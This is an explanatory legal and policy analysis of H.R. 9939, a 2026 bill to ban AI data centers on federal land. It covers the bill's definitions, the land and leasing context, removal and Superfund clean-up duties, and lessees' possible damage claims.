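# The No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act (H.R. 9939)

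## The bill and the land it concerns

Rep. Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act (H.R. 9939) in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban large AI data centers, and the infrastructure that serves them, from all land the United States owns or manages, including military bases. Federal agencies would have to remove any such data center already on their land, and the sites would have to be cleaned up.

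The bill's original cosponsors are five Democrats: Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, Adelita Grijalva of Arizona, Delia Ramirez of Illinois, Mark Pocan of Wisconsin and Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey. The House referred the bill to its Committee on Natural Resources, according to the official entry for the U.S. House of Representatives' *No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act* (2026). Four advocacy groups endorsed it, according to the Office of Rep. Rashida Tlaib's *Rep. Tlaib introduces a bill to ban AI data centers* (2026). The Center for Biological Diversity and Food & Water Watch are environmental organizations, the Climate Justice Alliance is a network of community groups, and Win Without War campaigns for a less military foreign policy. Win Without War's endorsement fits the bill because Tlaib presents it partly as a way to restrain the Pentagon's use of commercial AI.

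Many reports date the bill to August, apparently because TechRadar's *'Our corrupt, AI-addicted President cannot be allowed to sacrifice our federal lands'*, published on August 5, announced a "new bill" without saying when it was introduced. The article took its headline from Tlaib's attack on Donald Trump. The trade press had covered the bill earlier, in CoStar News's *Second recent US House proposal would limit data center projects* (2026), published on July 27. Much of the online discussion that followed was about electricity and water, according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Proposed bill sparks discussion about the environmental impacts of AI data centers*.

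### Data centers, megawatts and racks

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses large computer systems for training AI models or running them for users. The industry usually measures a data center's size by the most power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). A supply of 100 MW, running all year, would meet the needs of about 80,000 American households, according to *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Analysts call a site "hyperscale" if it exceeds roughly 100 MW and has at least 5,000 servers, and new hyperscale sites range from 100 to 1,000 MW. An earlier version of Tlaib's ban, which she submitted to the House Rules Committee in June, included a lower threshold of 20 MW, or about 16,000 households.

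Data centers this large often come with their own power stations. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) lists projects including one at Abilene, Texas, with 360 MW of new gas turbines on site, and one at Homer City, Pennsylvania, with 4,500 MW of capacity and a new gas pipeline. A ban that covered only the computer buildings would therefore leave out much of what neighbors object to.

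The amount of land data centers would use is a smaller matter, and neither side is really arguing that federal land would run out. One large campus proposed in Pennsylvania would put 18 buildings on about 700 acres. A thousand campuses of that size would cover around 0.1% of all federal land.

Inside the building, servers sit in racks, metal cabinets a little taller than a person. Power per rack, in kilowatts (thousandths of a megawatt), shows how densely the owner has packed the chips. An ordinary server processor draws 150 to 350 watts, while the graphics processors that do most AI work draw up to 700. The Congressional Research Service cites one measurement of a machine with eight such processors, which drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a model. Three of those machines in one rack would need about 24 kilowatts, more than the 20 kilowatts per rack that Tlaib used as another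 marker in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The 700-watt figure is for Nvidia's H100, which is no longer the newest chip, so racks installed in 2026 probably draw a good deal more.

Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. Data centers usually remove the heat by chilling the air in the room, and by one industry estimate cooling takes 38 to 40 percent of a data center's electricity. Liquid cooling removes heat before it spreads far into the room, either by piping liquid to individual chips or by submerging the electronics in a bath. This does not necessarily use much water, since the same liquid can be recirculated. Data centers lose water mainly in cooling towers, which spray it over surfaces and let it evaporate. A data center that cools its chips with air can have these towers too.

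### Who runs the land

The federal government owns roughly 640 million acres, about 28 percent of the country's land. Five agencies manage 96 percent of it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Land Ownership* (2026) lists their holdings as of September 30, 2024.

| Agency | Million acres | Main purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management (BLM), Interior Department | 244.4 | Grazing, energy, mining, recreation, conservation |
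| Forest Service, Agriculture Department | 193.1 | Timber, water, grazing, recreation, wildlife |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, Interior Department | 89.3 | Protection of animals and plants |
| National Park Service, Interior Department | 80.1 | Preservation and public enjoyment |
| Defense Department | 8.4 | Military training and testing |
| All others, including the Energy Department | about 25 | Laboratories, reservoirs, offices and much else |

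That count does not list the Energy Department separately, but the department's sites can be very large. Idaho National Laboratory, a nuclear research site in the eastern Idaho desert, is about 85 percent the size of Rhode Island, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Federal land is being used to 'power the global AI race'* (2025).

In H.R. 9939, "federal land" covers all the land in the table and excludes only land that the government holds in trust for tribes. "Public lands" is a narrower term for land run mainly by the Interior Department and the Forest Service. Tlaib and her allies use the two phrases more or less interchangeably in their statements, but the difference matters for the later bills, which cover only public lands and so exclude military bases and Energy Department laboratories.

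Most federal land is in the West. The five agencies hold 79.8 percent of Nevada and 0.3 percent of Iowa. Of the bill's six sponsors, only Grijalva represents a western state, Arizona, where the federal share is 38.5 percent. The share is 10 percent in Tlaib's Michigan and under 2 percent in Massachusetts and Illinois. Most of the land affected by the ban would therefore be outside the sponsors' states, though there are military bases throughout the country.

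The Energy and Defense Departments have small holdings but have been among the most active in offering sites, so acreage is a poor guide to where companies will build. Public lands still have large potential for data centers. On July 22, 2026, the day before Tlaib introduced her bill, the US Geological Survey published *Colocating artificial intelligence data centers with energy infrastructure on Federal public lands* (Whipple, Kurth and colleagues, 2026). The study identified an area nearly the size of Montana that may suit data centers, Olalde (2026) reported for ProPublica in *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*. Montana has 93 million acres, so that would be about a seventh of all federal land, though its possible suitability doesn't mean anyone plans to build there.

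### How a private company gets to build there

A company can obtain a right-of-way, sign a lease, or acquire the land outright.

A right-of-way is a permit to use a strip or parcel of federal land for a stated purpose without owning it. BLM grants them under the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976, and the Agriculture Department has the same power over Forest Service land. *Siting and Powering Data Centers on Federal Lands* (2025), a set of slides by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists the typical uses as power lines, renewable energy plants, fiber-optic cables, communications towers and pipelines. The holder must generally pay fair market value in advance, as the Interior Department noted in the Federal Register (2024). Data centers are new to this system. In June 2026, BLM approved one near Boulder City, Nevada, by amending a right-of-way it had granted for solar power.

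Developers usually lease the land for data centers on military bases and Energy Department sites. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) describes the Army's "enhanced use lease", under which the Army keeps the land and a developer pays for, builds and runs a data center on it for up to 50 years. The Army can inspect the site, and the developer must restore the land when the lease ends. The idea that companies should eventually clear their buildings off federal land therefore predates Tlaib's bill, which would change when they must do so. The Energy Department leases under other statutes and must first weigh its own need for the property, the condition of the site and the interests of local communities and tribes.

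Land that is sold or exchanged stops being federal, so a ban on data centers on federal land would no longer apply to it unless the government kept managing it. Agencies differ in how easily they can sell or exchange land, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Land Ownership* (2025). BLM has the most discretion. It can sell a tract that its land-use plan has identified for sale if the tract is uneconomic to manage, if the government no longer needs it, or if the sale would serve an important public objective. Economic development counts as such an objective, and a data center company would presumably cite it. BLM would then have to find that the objective could not prudently be achieved on other land and that it outweighs values such as recreation and scenery. BLM must charge at least fair market value, normally through competitive bidding, and must submit any sale of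 more than 2,500 acres to Congress first. A 1998 law makes sales easier around Las Vegas, where BLM still had 29,040 acres to dispose of under that law in March 2025.

In an exchange, the company gives the government land of equal value in the same state, with cash to cover any difference. The Forest Service can exchange land fairly broadly but sell it only in limited cases. The Park Service can hardly dispose of land at all. The Interior Secretary may, under certain conditions, redraw a park's boundary to add some land and remove some, but a minor change that only removes land requires an act of Congress. This may explain why a proposal in Virginia is structured as a swap. A company called Highland Digital wants to trade 73 acres of wetlands for 36 acres of Prince William Forest Park and put at least four data centers on the park land, according to *Data center Doug wants to manufacture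 intelligence on your public lands* (2026) by the Center for Western Priorities, an advocacy group opposed to the plan.

### What changes when the government is the landlord

On private land, a city or county usually decides through zoning whether a data center can be built, and residents can object in person. Federal land is generally exempt from local zoning, at least for public infrastructure, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*. It is less clear how far the exemption protects a private company's building. The Army's leases, for instance, require the developer to obey all "applicable" state and local laws, which leaves open which ones apply.

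The Constitution gives Congress power over federal property, and the Supreme Court has described that power as virtually unlimited. Congress could therefore let towns veto data centers on neighboring federal land or, as Tlaib proposes, forbid data centers on federal land altogether.

Boulder City shows the practical difference between city-owned and federal land. The city was considering a proposal from the developer Townsite Solar 2 for a data center on city-owned land, which it could refuse. BLM then approved a data center on federal land nearby, and the decision surprised city officials, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers* (2026).

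States and counties cannot tax federal land, but they can often tax what a private company owns or leases there. The statute that authorizes military leases expressly allows them to tax the leaseholder's interest. A data center on federal land is therefore not automatically tax-free, and what a county collects depends on state law and the terms of the deal. The federal government also partly compensates states and counties for much of the land they cannot tax, though generally not for active military bases. If the government sells the land, ordinary property tax and zoning apply.

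The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 can add a step for data centers on federal land, because it requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Granting a right-of-way across federal land, or leasing or selling the land, is a federal decision, so the act normally applies. A data center on private land may need no federal approval, in which case the act does not apply. The study may be a short assessment or a full environmental impact statement running to hundreds of pages, and agencies can skip it for types of action they have already found harmless.

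The National Environmental Policy Act requires the agency to examine and disclose a project's harm, but it does not forbid harmful projects. The disclosure informs opponents and often gives them grounds for a challenge. Doran and colleagues, who advise developers, warn that the combined requirements could make building on federal land too slow for the industry's needs. President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, issued exactly a year before Tlaib's bill, aims to speed up the process.

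On federal land, the agency that studies a project's harm is also the landlord, and it answers to a President who wants the project built. This awkward arrangement mostly doesn't arise on private land. In Nevada, one critic told the energy news site Heatmap that BLM had declined to examine or share some of the project's effects, and called that irresponsible and arguably illegal. Boulder City, which had no zoning power over the project, appealed to a board of administrative judges inside the Interior Department. The board put the project on hold on September 1, 2026, according to the law firm Beatty & Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026).

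## What the ban covers

Whether H.R. 9939 would ban a particular facility depends on how the bill defines an AI data center, associated infrastructure and federal land. Tlaib defined AI data centers and federal land in her amendment dated June 15, about five weeks before she introduced the bill. H.R. 9939 appears to keep both definitions and add one for associated infrastructure, though its wording may differ from the amendment's.

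Tlaib evidently borrowed her definition of an AI data center from the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which it matches almost word for word. Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced that bill on March 25. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws on AI products, jobs and the effects of data centers. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version on June 24, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The moratorium would let existing data centers keep running, so an overly broad definition would delay construction or upgrades. In Tlaib's bill, the same definition would determine which facilities agencies have to shut down and remove.

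### The test for an AI data center

The June amendment applies to "buildings, equipment, structures, and other stationary items, such as server racks". They form an AI data center if they pass this test:

> AI data center = one site AND common control AND [AI at scale OR (over 20 MW AND (20 kW to a rack OR liquid cooling))]

"One site" includes neighboring and "otherwise connected" sites. "Common control" means that the same company owns or operates everything, directly or through its parents and subsidiaries. These conditions stop a developer from escaping the ban by dividing a project on paper. If a company built four 15 MW halls side by side and gave each to a different subsidiary, they would count as one 60 MW facility. A building whose owner rents space to many customers would also count as one facility. But if two unrelated companies each had 15 MW on adjoining plots, their facilities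 would count separately. It is unclear how far "otherwise connected" extends. It might cover two sites ten miles apart that are joined by the owner's private fiber-optic cable.

A facility that meets both conditions qualifies if it also passes either a use test or a hardware test. It passes the use test if it serves "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale", with no minimum size. The hardware test applies regardless of what the computers do. It requires more than 20 megawatts, plus either racks that can receive at least 20 kilowatts or a cooling system that brings liquid to individual components or submerges them.

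The hardware test is a sensible guard against evasion. Without the test, an operator could win approval for a building by calling it a general cloud computing site, then fill it with AI work later. An inspector can also check cables and pipes more easily than software. But a facility that runs no AI, such as a large liquid-cooled cryptocurrency mine, would also legally count as an "Artificial Intelligence Data Center".

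The 20 MW threshold equals 1,000 racks at 20 kilowatts each. In practice fewer racks would reach it, because the amendment counts the whole site's power, including cooling. If cooling takes 40 percent, about 12 MW is left for the computers, or 600 racks. Denser equipment would reach the threshold with fewer racks still. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, uses about 309 kilowatts per cabinet, so 65 such cabinets would exceed 20 MW before any separate cooling load.

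The amendment's rack condition refers to power delivered "to a single server rack", so an ordinary 25 MW site would qualify once its owner wired one position for a 20-kilowatt rack. The rack wouldn't have to be running, because the test is whether the site is "designed or equipped" to deliver that power.

Ask Dr. Nandi, a physician's health website, describes a looser test in its account of H.R. 9939. It presents the 20 MW limit, the 20-kilowatt rack and liquid cooling as alternatives, so any one of them would be enough. A single liquid-cooled server at a federal research station would then be an AI data center, although Tlaib's office says the bill is about "large" ones. The website probably just condensed the definition. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* similarly describes the moratorium as covering any facility above 20 MW, though the Senate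 text also requires dense racks or liquid cooling.

### Four facilities

Here is how the June test works out for four facilities on federal land, assuming each has one site and one owner.

| Facility | AI at scale? | Over 20 MW? | 20 kW rack or liquid cooling? | AI data center? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MW, air-cooled, 8 kW racks, no AI work | No | Yes | No | No |
| 15 MW, serving a chatbot | Probably | No | Either way | Probably |
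| 1,800 MW campus of current AI racks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier supercomputer | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 30 MW site could hold about 2,250 racks, again allowing 40 percent for cooling, and would still be legal. It would draw twice as much power as the chatbot site and might evaporate more water, since air-cooled data centers can have cooling towers. This is an odd result if the concern is power, water and noise, because neighbors have no particular reason to care whether the servers run a chatbot or a payroll system. The site would lose its exemption if it added one dense rack or started running AI at scale.

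The chatbot site is below 20 MW, so whether the ban covers it depends on the use test. A machine with eight graphics processors was measured at 7.92 kW, so the site's 9 MW for computing could run about 1,100 such machines, or about 9,000 processors. A service of that size with many users would be "at scale" in any ordinary sense, but the amendment sets no numerical threshold for the term.

The ban would clearly cover the data center campus planned for the Energy Department's contaminated site at Paducah, Kentucky. The department has approved a plan for a campus of 1.8 gigawatts (1,800 MW), according to Fierce Network's *DOE greenlights $100B plan to turn Superfund site into data center*. That is 90 times the limit. The campus would meet the use test because its developers intend it for AI, and the hardware test because even a rack of three older AI machines would need about 24 kilowatts.

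The supercomputer Frontier is the surprising case. Its entry in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking, *Frontier*, lists its measured power as 24,607 kilowatts (24.6 MW). Each of its 74 cabinets uses about 15 times the amendment's rack figure, and water cools even the memory modules and network cards (Papatheodore, 2023, *Frontier Overview*). Frontier therefore meets the hardware test on both power and cooling. It may also meet the use test, since its designers intended it for AI as well as modeling and simulation, according to *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*.

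### What "at scale" might mean

"At scale" is the vaguest part of the test and the most important for smaller facilities. It could refer to the number of processors, the electricity they use, the size of the model or the number of people using it. A facility could be large by one of these measures and small by another. For example, a laboratory might train a small model on a few racks and then let millions of people use it.

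The June amendment doesn't define an "artificial intelligence model" either, or refer to the definition of AI that Congress adopted in 2020. Weather forecasters and hospitals now use AI for some routine work, and many federal hospitals and research stations are on federal land. A veterans' hospital that reads scans with AI on one rack of servers is presumably not operating at scale, but a weather center that produces AI forecasts for the whole country might be.

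President Trump's order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work. Tlaib could also have put a power threshold in the bill's use test, even one as low as 5 MW.

The 20 MW threshold in the hardware test doesn't settle what "at scale" means in the use test. A judge could read the phrase as meaning roughly 20 MW. The use test would still add something under that reading, because it would cover AI sites above 20 MW that avoid the hardware test by using air cooling and low-power racks. For example, an operator could put two of the eight-processor machines in each rack, for a total of about 16 kilowatts, and stay under the 20-kilowatt mark. But it seems more natural to read "at scale" as potentially covering sites well below 20 MW, because Tlaib attached the 20 MW limit only to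 the hardware test.

Federal agencies would first decide what "at scale" means, and under a President who wants more data centers they would have strong reason to read it narrowly. Opponents could then sue. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency, so a court would probably decide what the phrase means in practice in a lawsuit over a particular building.

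### The government's own computers

The June amendment has no exemption for government-owned computers. It overrides "any other provision of law", so a laboratory could not rely on an older statute that authorizes its research. It takes its definition of an agency from the general law on administrative procedure, which covers nearly every executive body, including the intelligence agencies. Unless the final text of the bill has an exemption, the ban would apply to scientific, military and intelligence computing.

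The ban would have large consequences for science. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported in November that the United States has three of the world's four fastest supercomputers. All three are at national laboratories: El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore in California, Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne in Illinois. The ban would cover Frontier, which clearly meets the June test, and presumably El Capitan and Aurora, which are machines of the same class. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, which helps the government maintain them without explosive tests.

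Oak Ridge could not keep Frontier outside the ban by running it more slowly. Cutting its load by a fifth would bring it just under 20 MW, but the amendment also counts "maximum rated power capacity". The OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing center that runs Frontier, says electricians installed equipment for more than 40 MW in the machine's room.

The ban could also cover new machines. The chipmaker AMD is developing two supercomputers with the Energy Department in a $1 billion deal, and the first, Lux, entered the world ranking at number 14 in November (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). If the department uses such machines for AI at scale, the ban would cover them on federal land, whatever their power.

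Tlaib probably didn't mean to abolish scientific supercomputers. In her announcement, she attacks Big Tech, the President and the Pentagon but doesn't mention research computing. She more likely took a definition written for a pause in construction and used it in an order to remove existing data centers. A short exemption for government-owned research machines would fix this.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has proposed a ban that avoids the problem. The ban, set out in *No Private Data Centers on Federal Land*, would stop agencies from leasing land or granting easements (rights to use land for a purpose such as a pipeline) to private developers of AI infrastructure. Frontier could stay because the government owns it. Another of the institute's proposals would go further and allow data centers on federal land only if they are publicly owned and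 serve public research.

Tlaib does intend to restrict military computing. The Pentagon has asked for $30 billion for secure AI data centers, which would support battle management, threat analysis and supply chains, according to TechRadar. But the ban restricts only where the computers are. The Pentagon could still rent computing from data centers on private land, and might then depend more on the companies that run them. The ban also wouldn't cover computers in aircraft, ships and vehicles, since its definition is limited to "stationary items".

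Intelligence agencies could have trouble complying with the ban. The National Security Agency is headquartered at Fort Meade, an Army base in Maryland, and would have to remove any computing there that meets the bill's test. An exemption for intelligence work would be easy to write, but a broad one could let the Pentagon keep much of what Tlaib wants to stop.

### Federal land and tribal land

The June amendment defines federal land as "all land owned or managed by the United States" and names Defense Department land specifically. The word "managed" might extend the ban to private land that an agency leases and runs, since the United States arguably manages that land. AI Now's proposed conditions apply to both federal land and waters, but the amendment refers only to land, so a floating data center off the coast would probably be outside the ban.

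The definition excludes land that the United States holds in trust for a tribe or a member of a tribe. The government has legal title to this land, but the tribe or individual has the right to benefit from it. Without the exclusion, the words "owned ... by the United States" would cover much reservation land. The exclusion lets tribes decide whether to host a data center, subject to the ordinary federal rules on leasing trust land.

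The exclusion depends on who holds the land and for whom, so it doesn't cover every place that matters to a tribe. Many tribes have treaty rights to hunt, fish or gather on public lands outside their reservations. Those lands are still federal under the amendment, so the ban would apply there even if the tribe wanted the project.

### Power lines, pipelines and other associated infrastructure

The bill bans "associated infrastructure" on federal land, according to the Office of Rep. Rashida Tlaib. The health website Ask Dr. Nandi says the term includes power lines and substations, gas plants and the pipelines that feed them, backup generators, and water or cooling equipment. The term does not appear in the June amendment, and adding it seems to be the biggest change Tlaib made to the bill's coverage. She also added a clean-up duty under the Superfund law, according to the website.

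The addition covers equipment that the June amendment left out. Under that amendment, equipment counts as part of an AI data center only if its owner or operator is the same as the data center's, or under common control with it. Large projects often have several owners or operators. At Paducah, for example, the parties include the investment firm Brookfield, the energy company NextEra and three local or regional power suppliers. The June ban would not have covered a gas plant or power line owned by one of the suppliers, even if it served only the data center.

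When the U.S. Department of Energy asked companies for ideas about building on its land, it similarly defined "AI infrastructure" to include cooling, transmission, substations, energy storage and any source of generation. The health website's list includes only natural gas plants and backup generators. A company could still build a nuclear reactor or a solar farm on federal land to supply a data center elsewhere if the bill's list is complete, but not if the items are only examples.

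A power line to a private site is the hardest case. Suppose a company builds a data center on its own land in Nevada, and the utility needs to run a line across two miles of BLM land to reach it. The June amendment would allow the line because it is not an AI data center and has a different owner. Under H.R. 9939, the line's legality depends on whether the infrastructure ban applies only when the data center itself is on federal land. According to the health website, the bill prohibits an AI data center "or its associated infrastructure on federal land". This most naturally means that the line would be illegal wherever the data center is.

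If the ban covers power lines that cross federal land to reach data centers on private land, the bill would affect much of the private land in the West. Five federal agencies hold almost four-fifths of Nevada, so a long power line there can hardly avoid federal land. A developer could look for a route over private land, move the project or generate electricity on site. On-site generation would often mean gas turbines, whose emissions would undercut the air quality benefits that supporters cite for the bill.

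A literal reading would also require the agency to remove a utility's existing line across a national forest if the line supplies both a city and a data center. A court would probably reject that reading if the text allowed another. The text would allow one if it limited the term to equipment that solely or mainly serves a data center. Heatmap reported that the developer at Boulder City planned to connect its data center directly to an existing substation. The definition should specify whether such a substation becomes "associated" with a data center once the two are connected.

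The same question comes up on military land, where the Defense Department can grant easements for transmission lines, substations, pipelines and pumping stations, according to Perkins Coie. NJTODAY.NEWS's *More than 160 groups urge Congress to bar AI data centers* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 160 groups that support the bill counted at least 35 pending applications on BLM land for data centers "and related infrastructure", covering over 24,000 acres. The June amendment would not block any of those applications that are only for lines or pipelines, but it seems H.R. 9939 would.

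The infrastructure ban could also undercut the exclusion for tribes. A tribe might approve a data center on its trust land, but the only practical route for a power line or water pipe might cross a national forest or BLM land. Unless the bill makes an exception for infrastructure that serves trust land, that line or pipe would be illegal even though the data center itself would be allowed.

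## Shutdown, removal and clean-up

If H.R. 9939 became law, agencies would have 30 days to shut down the AI data centers on their land and start removing them. According to Ask Dr. Nandi, the bill allows no phase-out and makes no exception for data centers already running. The text of the June amendment, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same deadline and sets out the steps for shutdown and removal.

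### The first 30 days

Building or running an AI data center on federal land would become illegal as soon as the ban took effect. Each agency would have 30 days to stop work at any data center it operates or is building, and to order its lessees to stop work at theirs. By the same deadline, the agency would have to begin removing its own data centers, "including by demolition or deconstruction". For a leased data center, it would only have to order the removal, and the amendment sets no date by which the lessee must start.

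Thirty days is a short time to empty a working data center. Copying 100 petabytes (100 million gigabytes) of data out of one at 100 gigabits per second would take about 93 days. The operator could move the drives by truck instead, but would need somewhere to plug them in. A cloud company with spare machines in other states could probably manage this, but a weapons laboratory would find it much harder because its classified work needs a secure building.

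The removal order might not cover every data center. It applies to agencies that operate, lease, have built or are building one. Near Boulder City, BLM approved a data center under a right-of-way, which isn't a lease in the usual sense. The company could argue that BLM has no duty to require it to clear the site. The company still couldn't run the data center, because the ban on operation has no such limit.

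The amendment imposes no fines. If a company ignored an order to leave, the government would presumably go to court to evict it. If an agency ignored the deadline, supporters of the ban could sue, because federal courts can compel an agency to do what a statute plainly requires.

### What the text leaves open

The June amendment has no deadline for finishing the removal. An agency could start on day 30 and take ten years to finish. The data center would still have to stay shut down, so a slow demolition would mainly affect the land. But an idle building with its power supply intact could reopen quickly if Congress changed the law. The agency might also sell the site before finishing the removal, and the duty to remove the building "from Federal land" would then arguably lapse.

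The amendment also provides no funding. Lessees would presumably pay to demolish their own buildings, but the government would have to pay to remove its own. Agencies may not spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so an agency could be legally required to demolish a data center without having the funds to do it.

Neither the President nor an agency head could waive the ban, and the amendment has no exception for national security. An intelligence agency that couldn't move its computing in 30 days would need another act of Congress to stay within the law. The amendment also has no provision on compensation for lessees. H.R. 9939 may have provisions on some of these points, but neither Ask Dr. Nandi nor Rep. Rashida Tlaib's office mentions any.

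### Clean-up under the Superfund law

The bill adds a duty to clean up the sites. Tlaib's office says that it "mandates site remediation", without naming a statute. TechRadar reports that the sites would be decontaminated, and the Public Health Communications Collaborative says that the land would be restored. Only Ask Dr. Nandi mentions the Superfund law, and it also says that removal must include restoring natural resources. This detail is specific enough that it probably comes from the bill, but the exact wording would matter a great deal because the Superfund law is a poor fit for most data centers.

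Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, after the discovery of toxic waste beneath the Love Canal neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. It applies when a hazardous substance escapes into the environment or threatens to. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up the site and send the bill to those responsible, or order them to do the work. Four groups can be liable:

- the current owner or operator of the site
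- anyone who owned or operated it when the disposal took place
- anyone who arranged for the disposal
- transporters who chose the site.

Liability doesn't depend on fault. If nobody can reasonably divide the harm among the polluters, one of them may have to pay the whole bill and then try to recover the others' shares. A trust fund helps pay for clean-up at sites where no responsible party can.

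The government owns federal land, and the law makes federal agencies liable in the same way as private parties. The trust fund generally can't pay for long-term clean-up of federally owned sites, so the agency uses its own budget and can try to recover money from a tenant that caused the pollution. The Defense and Energy Departments run the clean-ups on their own land, with EPA oversight at the most contaminated sites, so the agency that invited a data center in could also end up supervising its clean-up.

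In the Superfund law, "removal" means dealing with hazardous substances that have escaped or might escape. But a data center may have contaminated nothing, and an intact building full of servers isn't a hazardous substance. Some data centers could leak lead from backup batteries or ethylene glycol, an antifreeze used in some cooling systems. Diesel from the backup generators seems more likely to spill, but the Superfund law excludes petroleum, so other laws would have to cover it.

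The Superfund law's provisions on natural resources have a similar limit. They make polluters pay to restore land, water and wildlife, but only for damage caused by a hazardous substance. They would not apply if a developer bulldozed 200 acres of desert tortoise habitat without releasing such a substance. A duty to remove the foundations, reshape the ground and replant it would do more for that land. H.R. 9939 may itself create such a duty, in which case its reference to the Superfund law would matter less.

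The Superfund law is more relevant at a site that was already polluted, such as Paducah, where demolition could disturb contaminated soil. A company there could face claims over waste that the government left decades earlier, because the law holds current operators liable. Tenants have some defenses, and a careful company would also seek protection in its lease.

The Superfund law bars most court challenges to a clean-up until the work is finished, so a company might be unable to contest the demolition of its building beforehand. The law also lets the President exempt Defense and Energy Department sites for national security reasons, for a year at a time. The President might therefore be able to postpone the clean-up of a military data center but not its shutdown.

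### What a company with a lease could claim

A company with a signed lease probably couldn't prevent the shutdown, but it would have a good claim for damages. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators couldn't afford to close all the failing savings banks, so they encouraged healthier firms to take them over. In return, the regulators let the buyers count an accounting asset, roughly the gap between a failed bank's debts and what it owned, toward the reserves that banks must hold. In 1989 Congress banned the practice. Three of the banks sued, two after regulators had seized them. Seven of the nine justices held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

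Justice David Souter's main opinion treated the regulators' promise as a kind of insurance. Congress could still change the law, but the government had agreed to bear the cost if it did. Souter borrowed Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow. That person can't make it rain but has taken on the risk of a dry day. One of the banks had also agreed to obey all applicable statutes. Souter held that this required the bank to follow the new law but did not take away its claim for breach. Data center leases are likely to contain similar clauses.

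The government's main defense would be the sovereign acts doctrine, under which it is not liable as a contractor for what it does as a lawmaker, provided that the act is "public and general". In the standard example, Horowitz bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department. The government's railroad agency stopped all rail freight shipments of silk, and the price fell before his silk arrived. He recovered nothing because the embargo affected the sale only incidentally.

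H.R. 9939 is much less general than the silk embargo because it applies only to land the government owns or manages. Nearly every private data center it closed would be there under an agreement with the government. In *Winstar*, Souter wrote that a law fails this test if it frees the government from its own contracts to a substantial degree. Only three justices supported that part of the opinion, so it isn't binding. But three others, led by Justice Antonin Scalia, thought the doctrine couldn't help a government that had tried to cancel the essential bargain of a contract. The government could reply that the 1989 law rescued it from bad deals, while Tlaib's ban would cost it rent, but the company would probably still win on this point.

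Sanders's moratorium would be easier to defend, since it would stop construction on private land too.

Even a general law would not automatically excuse the government. Souter's opinion, with a fourth vote on this part, also required the change in the law to contradict a basic assumption of the deal. The government failed that test because banking rules change often. It would have similar difficulty meeting the test for any data center lease signed after July 2026, because a ban was already before Congress by then.

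*Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000) is closer to the facts of a data center lease because it concerned leases of federal property. In 1981, Mobil and Marathon each paid more than $78 million for the right to look for oil off North Carolina, but they still needed further permits (Oil & Gas Journal, *High court upholds damages due oil firms for voided leases*, 2000). After they submitted an exploration plan in 1990, a new law, the Outer Banks Protection Act, stopped the Interior Department from approving it for at least 13 months, according to Oyez. In its brief, the government raised the alternative of extending the leases rent-free to make up for the delay (U.S. Department of Justice, *Mobil Oil Exploration and Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States*).

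The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the companies should get their $156 million back, without having to show that they would have found oil. An appeals court later refused to reduce the refund to reflect a fall in oil prices, according to the ruling published by Justia. Tlaib's ban would break a lease more completely than the Outer Banks law did, and extending the lease would not remedy a permanent ban.

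The wording of the lease could still defeat a claim. The military leasing statute requires a clause that lets the military revoke the lease at any time, unless the secretary in charge finds that omitting it would promote national defense or the public interest. A company whose lease has that clause might recover little. Lenders would hesitate to finance a billion-dollar building on those terms, so large data center leases probably omit the clause or provide for a payment on termination.

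The company could also bring a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The lease and any buildings the company owns are both property. Courts usually prefer to treat disputes over government contracts as claims for breach of contract, so the Fifth Amendment claim would matter most if the contract claim failed.

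Two Supreme Court decisions from 1973 suggest how such a claim might go. In *Almota Farmers Elevator v. United States*, the government took over land that a grain company leased from a railroad. It had to pay for the value of the company's buildings over their useful life, allowing for the chance that the railroad would have renewed the lease. In *United States v. Fuller*, the government did not have to pay for the value that a ranch gained from its permits to graze cattle on nearby federal land. A data center would therefore probably have a stronger claim if it held a long lease, like the grain company, than if it depended on a revocable permit, like the ranch.

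The publicity around Tlaib's bill could help the company's contract claim, because the government would find it harder to call a ban unexpected. But it could weaken the takings claim, because in many takings cases courts also consider what the company could reasonably have expected when it invested, and a company that built after July 2026 had some warning.

### One campus, four possible claims

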